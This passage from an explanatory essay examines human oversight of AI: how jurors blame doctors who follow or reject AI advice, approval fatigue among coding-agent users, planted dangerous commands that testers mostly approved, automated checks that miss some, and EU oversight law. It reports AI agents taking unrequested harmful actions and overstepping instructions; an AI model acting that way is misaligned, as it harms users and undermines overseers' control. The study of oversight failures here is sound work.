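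2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* adds that the first two figures did not differ significantly, and neither did the corresponding figures in a second case, about a chest abnormality. Agreeing with a mistaken AI therefore gave radiologists no clear protection, but contradicting a correct one considerably increased their perceived liability. If the same pattern held in the cancer stories, much of the gap Tobia and colleagues found would be a penalty for rejecting advice that turned out to be right.

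Some of that penalty may be fair. A radiologist who sees the AI's flag has a reason to look again, so missing the bleed after a warning is arguably worse than missing it without one. How much worse depends on the AI's false alarm rate. If nine out of ten flags are false alarms, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them and will occasionally be wrong. Jurors who don't know that rate can't tell this radiologist from a careless one.

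Bernstein's team gave some participants information about the AI's error rates. In the stroke case, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were also told how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that once they know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

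This explanation doesn't fit that result, because the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Participants may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see. Or, if the error rate was low, they may have thought it sensible to trust an all-clear. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who hopes that publishing error rates will encourage independent judgment, because the same figures could excuse a radiologist for relying on the AI.

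### Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the AI was always right and only the radiologist's workflow varied. In their preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

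The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, and the AI was right in both, so the AI being right can't explain the drop. The 53% is also close to the 56% who found against a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, which used the same case. Reading the scan first without the AI may have removed most of the penalty for contradicting it, though this compares different groups of people.

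Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading. The increase is 41% by the preprint's counts. Penn State also notes that the researchers did not investigate why.

There are at least two possible explanations. Two readings may look more careful than one, or an opinion formed before the flag appeared may show that the radiologist had reasons for it and didn't just dismiss the AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied the number of readings and their order together. A third group in which the radiologist read the scan twice, both times after seeing the flag, would help. According to AJMC (2026), a news site on managed health care, it is also unclear whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses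 the abnormality too.

Suppose two bank clerks, in identical cases, override a system's correct recommendation to freeze an account, and a thief empties it. One clerk had noted "regular payment to landlord, no sign of fraud" before seeing the recommendation, while the other saw the recommendation first and dismissed it. If people judge clerks as they judge radiologists, the manager will blame the first clerk less, even though the customer lost the same amount.

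Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, argues that the risk of blame encourages radiologists to go along with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients. That is plausible, but the effect on an individual decision may be small. Suppose that a radiologist considers losing a lawsuit 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and that every patient with a missed bleed sues. With no AI, jurors side with the patient 56% of the time. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding lawsuits and false alarms would call a scan clear if the chance of a bleed was below about 8%. If the AI's flag raises the risk of losing to 75%, the cut-off falls to about 6%. The added risk of blame would therefore change the decision only for scans with a 6% to 8% chance of a bleed.

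The effect is small because missing a bleed was already far worse than a false alarm. Blame would matter more where the two errors are about equally bad for the overseer. If a clerk expects a 56% chance of serious trouble after either kind of error, the clerk should override a freeze when it is more likely than not to be wrong. If the chance of trouble after a wrongful override rises to 75%, the clerk needs to be about 57% sure that the freeze is wrong before overriding it.

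### Acting or departing from what people expect

One possible explanation for the radiology and chemotherapy results is that people blame someone more for harm that follows a departure from a norm, meaning what people usually do or are supposed to do. Norm theory makes a similar claim about regret. Omission bias can't explain these results, because the radiologist calls the scan clear in every version and every doctor prescribes a dose of chemotherapy.

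The chemotherapy results fit this explanation fairly well. The story describes the AI as part of the hospital's routine, so a doctor who rejects standard advice breaks two norms, and participants judged that doctor most harshly. A doctor who accepts standard advice breaks neither. When the AI recommends the high dose, the doctor has to break one of them, and the ratings fall in between.

Tobia and colleagues also asked participants whether most doctors would have made the same decision. The answers followed the same pattern as the reasonableness ratings, which suggests that people judge how reasonable a decision is partly by how common they think it is. This evidence is fairly weak, because participants had just rated the decision's reasonableness and may have wanted their answers to match.

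There is better evidence that norms about *treatment* matter. Participants preferred doctors who gave the standard dose, both among those who accepted the AI's advice, when the AI was always wrong, and among those who rejected it, when the AI was always right. Whether the AI was right therefore can't explain the preference in either group. These experiments leave open whether people also see following the AI as a norm, because every doctor who rejected the AI's advice was rejecting correct advice.

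The replication allows a rough check of a prediction from the norm explanation. Tobia and colleagues expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as more doctors used AI. Three years after their study, with AI in much wider use, the penalty for rejecting the advice had shrunk among Americans. The two studies recruited participants differently, which might explain the change, and participants may not have known how common AI was in hospitals. But the comparison does not support the prediction so far.

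The norm explanation predicts no large difference in blame between the standby driver's two errors. The standby driver's job is to correct the main driver's mistakes and otherwise leave the car alone, so a bad intervention and a missed one both break the rules of the job. Participants did blame the standby driver heavily for both. Awad and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people are more likely to see an event as the cause of an outcome when it breaks a norm. In the bad intervention, the main driver behaved correctly, and a machine in that role received only 16 points of blame.

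If norms matter, people won't always blame overriding more than accepting. In a fraud team that normally stops a third of all freezes, letting an obviously mistaken one through would be surprising, and a manager might blame the clerk more for that than for stopping it. Experiments could test this directly by varying how often the doctors or radiologists in the stories override the AI, but none of these did.

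### How responsible overseers feel

An overseer's own sense of responsibility could affect how carefully they check before the outcome, whereas other people's blame comes afterward. In Skitka's flight experiment, for example, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors. The design of the overseer's controls might influence how responsible they feel.

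In *Don't blame me*, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos, and in each one the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

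Participants whom the AI left with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They were also the only group whose decisions improved when their options were restricted. Among the other participants, the number of options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt, so people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

According to the paper's abstract, the number of options did not change how responsible participants held the AI or its developer. The results section reports the same for the developer, but it reports a significant difference for the AI between participants with one option and those with six, without making the direction clear. It is therefore too early to conclude either that the overseers' lost responsibility disappeared or that they passed it to the AI.

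Even participants with only one action could reject it. The paper calls this a *pseudo-choice* because rejecting every action couldn't get the drone out of trouble. A clerk who can either approve a loan refusal or leave it in the queue has a similar choice, since the applicant gets no money either way. Participants seldom rejected every action. The paper's counts for the four groups add up to 50 deliberate rejections out of 2,800 decisions, while its discussion gives 44, but both are below 2%. One reasonable explanation is that rejecting was pointless. Another is that the AI had been right in every previous round, so participants had little reason to reject what it left them.

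The paper warns that designers could use pseudo-choices to make overseers look responsible when they have no real control. It also says that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the last round of the experiment casts doubt on that. The researchers had made every action in that round crash the drone, even the ones that looked sensible, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants with two or more buttons still felt more responsible than those with one, apparently because their choice looked real.

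One complication is that participants with several options could also have crashed the drone in earlier rounds by picking the wrong one. The questionnaire asked about "the crash", so some of them may have been thinking of an earlier crash that they could have prevented. Participants with one option would have had few such crashes to remember. The questionnaire could have avoided this ambiguity by asking only about the last crash.

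Participants with one option saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This resembles a loss of what psychologists call the *sense of agency*, the feeling of bringing about an outcome oneself. But a questionnaire answered after a crash is a poor measure of what people felt when they pressed the button, because someone who has just seen a drone crash has a motive to point out that they had no other option.

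### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the parts of a car that crumple in a crash to protect the passengers. When the person takes the blame, this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

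Awad and colleagues' second study suggests how adding an overseer can have this effect. In one version, a fully autonomous car stays in its lane and kills the man, and the passenger can't intervene. In another, the car makes the same mistake, but the person inside has an override and doesn't use it.

| Average blame and causal responsibility, out of 100 | Machine or its maker | Person in the car |
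|---|---|---|
| No override | 75.6 | 32.6 |
| Override available but not used | 59.5 | 70.2 |

The override more than doubles the person's rating, which is reasonable, since the person could now have saved the man. But the machine's rating falls by 16 points, although it made the same mistake. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the blame it gets for a dangerous car by adding an override, even if hardly anyone can use it in time.

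The presence of a second driver doesn't explain this by itself. In the first study, a machine that made the same mistake as another machine got about 68 points, compared with 57 when it was the main driver with a human overseer. Humans got no similar reduction. A human standby driver averaged 73 when the main driver was a machine and 74 when it was another human. Participants also rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine as a poor driver. When the machine alone made a mistake, they blamed it about as much as a human who did the same. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine.

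These stories illustrate only part of Elish's idea. A person in a moral crumple zone gets blame out of proportion to their control, but the person in the car knows the facts, has a working override and decides not to use it, so a high rating is not unfair. To test the idea directly, researchers would need a story in which the override appears too late or doesn't work. The passenger with no override comes closest, and participants still gave that passenger 33 points, perhaps because they thought anyone who gets into such a car accepts some of the risk.

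In real cases, public attention has sometimes focused on the human and sometimes on the machine. After a man died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, the press spread a rumour that he had been watching a *Harry Potter* film, though an investigation found no evidence for it. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that their results hold outside the laboratory, but the crash is weak confirmation because it helped to motivate their research. They also mention a killing in San Francisco after a judge had released the suspect with the help of a risk-assessment algorithm. In that case, public attention focused mostly on the algorithm rather than the judge.

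One difference is that the driver was supposed to correct the car, while the algorithm was supposed to advise the judge. Someone who takes a system's advice seems to have an excuse ("I followed the recommendation"), while someone who supervises a system can be asked why they didn't stop it. Two anecdotes can't establish this, though, and the radiologists who agreed with a mistaken AI got no clear protection from its advice.

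Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient on manufacturers when a car and its human overseer both fail, which would give manufacturers little reason to improve. They point out that before the 1960s, juries and the public tended to blame drivers for crashes, and carmakers designed cars to protect their occupants only after the law required it. They therefore suggest that governments may have to set safety standards. However, online ratings are weak evidence of what juries would award, particularly because a victim's lawyer would have every reason to emphasize the role of the richer defendant.

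They also suggest that drivers might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the blame falls on the machine. According to their data, this would work only for a driver whom the machine has overridden. When a machine wrongly took the wheel from a human main driver and killed someone, participants gave the human 19 points of blame. When a human overseer let the machine's mistake stand, they gave the human 73 points and the machine 57.

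## Approving AI actions over and over

The experiments on blame asked people to judge a driver or a doctor on a single decision, but many overseers make the same kind of decision dozens of times a day. For example, an AI coding agent fixing a bug might stop to ask a programmer for permission to install a package, run the tests and delete a temporary folder. Programmers approve almost all such requests, even though omission bias should make them slow to approve when the agent needs approval before it acts.

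### From a decision to a keystroke

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company attributes these high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

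Pressing the key to approve a command is still an act, since the agent waits for it. But repetition removes most of what made approval different from doing nothing. Approving is the quickest way for the programmer to get back to work, while rejecting means reading the command and telling the agent what to do instead. After a few hundred prompts, the programmer may approve without thinking. A programmer who would approve a prompt whatever it contained gives the agent as much freedom as one who has turned the prompts off.

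Anthropic says that by June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed the approval prompts at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. In those sessions, the agent no longer waits for approval and acts unless the user stops it.

Clicking "don't ask again" may not reflect a considered preference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure, among other things. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. For example, someone who approves ten deletions just before a deadline may not have decided that deletions are fine in general.

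### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped checking. Suppose an agent sends the same 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, to two programmers. One reads every request and rejects the 10 dangerous ones, along with 20 safe ones because she prefers another method. The other reads none of them but rejects 30 because he has thought of new instructions for the agent. Both approve 97% of the requests, although only the first programmer checked them.

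| | Reads everything | Reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests rejected, of 990 | 20 | 30 |
| Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The colleague might stop a dangerous request by luck, but he would probably stop none. We can tell these programmers apart only if we know which requests were dangerous, either because one later caused damage or because an experimenter planted it.

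Anthropic supports its interpretation by comparing permission prompts with plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The plan rejections show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. The gap between the two rates is weaker evidence that they neglect the prompts, because a plan contains much more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to revise it. Once a user has agreed to a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable.

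The fall in rejections, from 7% of prompts in March to 3% in August, is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the newer users may have given it simpler work. Anthropic doesn't explain the change or say whether it counted prompts in the same way both times.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic has also run the kind of test that could distinguish between the two programmers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

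The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace manual approval stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' reviews to the check would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

Testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who approved everything quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may reflect who got that far rather than a change in attention. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

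Late in a session, testers stopped only 5% of dangerous commands, barely more than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject. The comparison is loose because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe prompts. Without that number, nobody can separate the testers' sensitivity from their criterion.

Anthropic commissioned the study and was justifying a product change. A week after the announcement, new sessions on several of its plans were to start with the company's own automated check, which had done so well in the study, instead of manual approval. The testers had less reason to be careful than people whose own files were at risk, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. It is unclear how much they resembled ordinary users. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon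 Willison on his blog calls them "paid developers".

Willison also points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic had reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic also conceded that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. This is compatible with the August result if few users are that careful.

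Anthropic also offers evidence from real work, but it is less convincing than the experiment. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure, so the sessions with manual approval may have involved more dangerous work.

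### Tests by other researchers

In two experiments from outside the company, people stopped much more than 13.6% of bad requests, though under easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary permission prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 110 of 120 safe ones (92%).

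Even an attentive volunteer could make these mistakes, because the prompt often didn't reveal the danger. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the volunteer knew what the agent had done earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send a report to an approved auditor after building it from data that the user had forbidden it to share. Another 20 volunteers, who saw the relevant earlier steps and a statement of their combined effect, approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of safe ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative prompts as a contributing cause in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code inside the script.

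These results also confirm that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch unsafe requests. If only one request in a thousand had been unsafe, the volunteers with the ordinary prompt would have approved 91.6% of requests overall, whether they approved 55% of the unsafe ones or none.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who didn't work in software. One group of 34 supervised an assistant through a simulated day and approved or denied each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. All but four people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away.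 Without the phone call, the approval rate drops to 32%.

Another 44 people in Yan's experiment had to decide only ten of the actions, including all seven unrequested ones. Despite having fewer prompts, they still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. This suggests that people approve questionable actions for reasons other than tiredness, although the experiment is a weak test of fatigue because even the people with 18 prompts spent only about two and a half minutes on them.

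### Rare dangers and fading attention

In both experiments, people should have rejected more than a third of the requests. Such requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

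The tools were just as visible when they were rare. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner and to expect to find nothing, so most of the effect is a change in criterion (how readily they report a target) and not in sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from other objects). If the same happens with permission prompts, a safer agent would make its overseer less likely to catch the dangerous requests that remain.

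Attention also fades with time on a task, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals on long watches. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring comes from this kind of research.

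Mackworth's volunteers could miss a signal by looking away. A programmer can't miss a permission prompt in that way, because it halts the agent until someone answers, but may fail to take in what it contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on warnings that fits this case better, showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Either this effect or the vigilance decrement would produce the decline that Anthropic reported, but a rest break might help with the vigilance decrement and do little for someone who has seen the same prompt many times.

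Approving requests without reading them can be sensible when little is at stake. Suppose one request in 2,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. A programmer would then spend more than five and a half hours reading for each dangerous request. That isn't worthwhile if the worst outcome is an hour of lost work, but it is if the agent can delete a customer's database. The habit of not reading becomes dangerous when someone learns it on low-risk projects and carries it over to high-risk ones.

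One mistake by the agent may make people pay attention again, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code failed a visible check on two tasks, passed it despite a hidden defect on two, and was correct on two. The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

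When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. But the second figure comes from six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). They improved more clearly between the two halves of the experiment, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, Dissanayake and colleagues had shown participants how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but people may also check more carefully after learning that they have missed something.

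### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Repetition can also lead people to override a system out of habit. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can dismiss the warning with a click, usually after choosing a reason from a list. Heeding it means finding another drug or a different dose, and perhaps phoning a colleague. Because the software is advising against the prescription, a doctor who habitually dismisses the warning is overriding the software.

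Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Doctors who dismiss every alert and programmers who approve every command may both be giving whichever answer lets them carry on working. Trust in the software can't explain both habits, since the programmers seem too trusting and the doctors too suspicious. A dislike of action can't explain them either, because approving a command and dismissing an alert each take a click.

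A high override rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate. Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), found that doctors overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-function alerts. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides justified, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference. Many allergy alerts concern drugs that the patient has already taken without harm, so a doctor who dismisses them by reflex will usually be right. Dismissing a kidney alert by reflex is a serious mistake if the patient's kidneys can't clear the drug.

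### Approving less and interrupting more

Programmers who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising their agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data published in February, compared people at different levels of experience with Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

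Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, experienced users may have mostly stopped checking individual actions and interrupt for other reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, pointing out that even experienced users do not interrupt more than 90% of turns.

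A rough calculation shows that the change of strategy is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at a higher fixed rate when they don't, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For the shift away from manual approval alone to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% without it, which is a very wide gap. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Experienced users are also an unusual group, since the data cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

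Why people interrupt an agent is more informative than how often they do. When Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, though a few of the corrections may have prevented damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, more said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

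Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who give their agents more autonomy compensate by being more careful elsewhere. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they can't show what problems closer review would have caught.

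Experienced users do seem to monitor the agent, but mainly to check that the work is going in the right direction. That can be a good use of their time, because misunderstood tasks are common and these users are well placed to notice them. But it offers little protection against a command that deletes the wrong folder in half a second. Interrupting only helps if the user sees the action coming, and someone who has left the agent running for 45 minutes probably won't.

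Damage reports don't show how much protection users lose by giving up approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports, or 28%. Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in 20% to 40% of sessions. If that range also applied to the agents in the reports, automatic approval would be no more common among the accidents than in ordinary use.

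Anthropic's change of default may help explain the February figures. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and VS Code sessions now start with the automated check, so new users no longer begin by approving each action. If these users interrupt the agent about as often as experienced users did in February, the earlier increase in interruptions probably came from giving up manual approval. If they still interrupt only about 5% of turns, experience or harder tasks would be the better explanation. Measuring how many dangerous actions users stop would still require planted errors.

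## What the law counts as human review

When a programmer approves a command without reading it, the log still shows an approval. But if a bank clerk approves an AI system's loan refusal without reading it, a court applying data protection law may have to decide whether a person made the decision at all. That question comes before the one jurors consider in a malpractice case, which is whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

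### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 22, a bank may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

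A bank might argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated, and so fall outside Article 22, because a clerk clicks to approve every refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

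The Court rejected this view, reasoning as follows:

1. A "decision" can be anything that significantly affects a person, including the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing.
3. The score significantly affected applicants because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".
4. So where a lender draws strongly on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

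The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank generally couldn't. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the German court seriously doubted whether German law provided one.

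The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. The finding also concerns only what happens to people with low scores, so a bank could refuse many people with good scores and still draw strongly on the low ones.

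A bank's refusal rate, like a programmer's approval rate, doesn't show whether anyone checked. If clerks read every low-scoring applicant's file and conclude for themselves that almost none can afford the loan, the bank could fairly say it does not draw strongly on the score. But it would need better evidence than its refusal rate, such as what its clerks do when payslips contradict the score.

The SCHUFA case involved a scoring company, a lender and an applicant. If a bank runs its own AI system, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because the bank has access to both the system and the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, nevertheless read the judgment to mean that a decision is automated if it rests decisively on the system's output, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. Their reading is an inference, because the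 Court's reasoning about the score did not discuss what powers the banks' employees had. If it is right, giving a clerk an override button doesn't take the bank outside Article 22.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and lists what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit assessment. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the text as amended in July 2026. These are its main clauses:

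| Clause | What it requires | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Knowledge |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Knowledge |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Knowledge |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to intervene |
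| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Power to intervene |
| 14(5) | Nobody acts on certain biometric matches until two competent people have separately confirmed them | Considered acceptance |

Paragraph 4 enables people to consider a decision before accepting it but doesn't require them to. Even if the provider has supplied everything the paragraph lists, a clerk who understands the lending system, knows about automation bias and has a working override could still let every refusal through unread.

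Article 14 also does not specify whether an AI decision should take effect by default. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but a provider could either require human approval before the system acts or let it act unless a person vetoes the decision. No clause specifies how much time an overseer should have for each case, although a court could decide that eighteen seconds per file is too short for effective oversight.

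Only paragraph 5 sets a condition on acceptance. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, and requires two people to confirm a match before anyone may act on it. This is a form of approval before action, because nobody may use the match if the two people do nothing. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

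A second reviewer's value depends on how independent the two reviewers' mistakes are. Suppose each reviewer confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false matches get past both. But if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the share could be close to 10%. In Skitka's flight experiment, a second crew member made no detectable difference, but those pairs worked side by side. Separate checks should at least make it harder for one reviewer to rely on the other.

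### When these rules apply

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not. According to the National Law Review, the rules for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them:

- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment.
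- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

Systems already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a lending system in 2027 and never changes its design significantly could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

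The same amendment weakened the duty in Article 4, which already applied. Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI, such as clerks, know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### Who must make overseers aware of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It places the duty on the provider, but the bias occurs among people working for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. For example, a software company can warn a bank clerk about over-reliance but can't stop the bank from sending that clerk two hundred files an hour.

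Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty because Article 26(2) requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those overseers. They call this reading only plausible, because the clause doesn't mention automation bias.

They also expect some providers to try to meet the duty by only adding a notice to the manual. They think that would be insufficient because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so the measures have to work. The mixed results of Vicente and Matute's warnings and Skitka's training support their concern.

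However, a duty to produce real awareness is hard to enforce. One wrongly accepted refusal can't prove automation bias, because the clerk may have checked the file and been fooled by a forged payslip. Repeating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for signs that the clerk wasn't paying attention.

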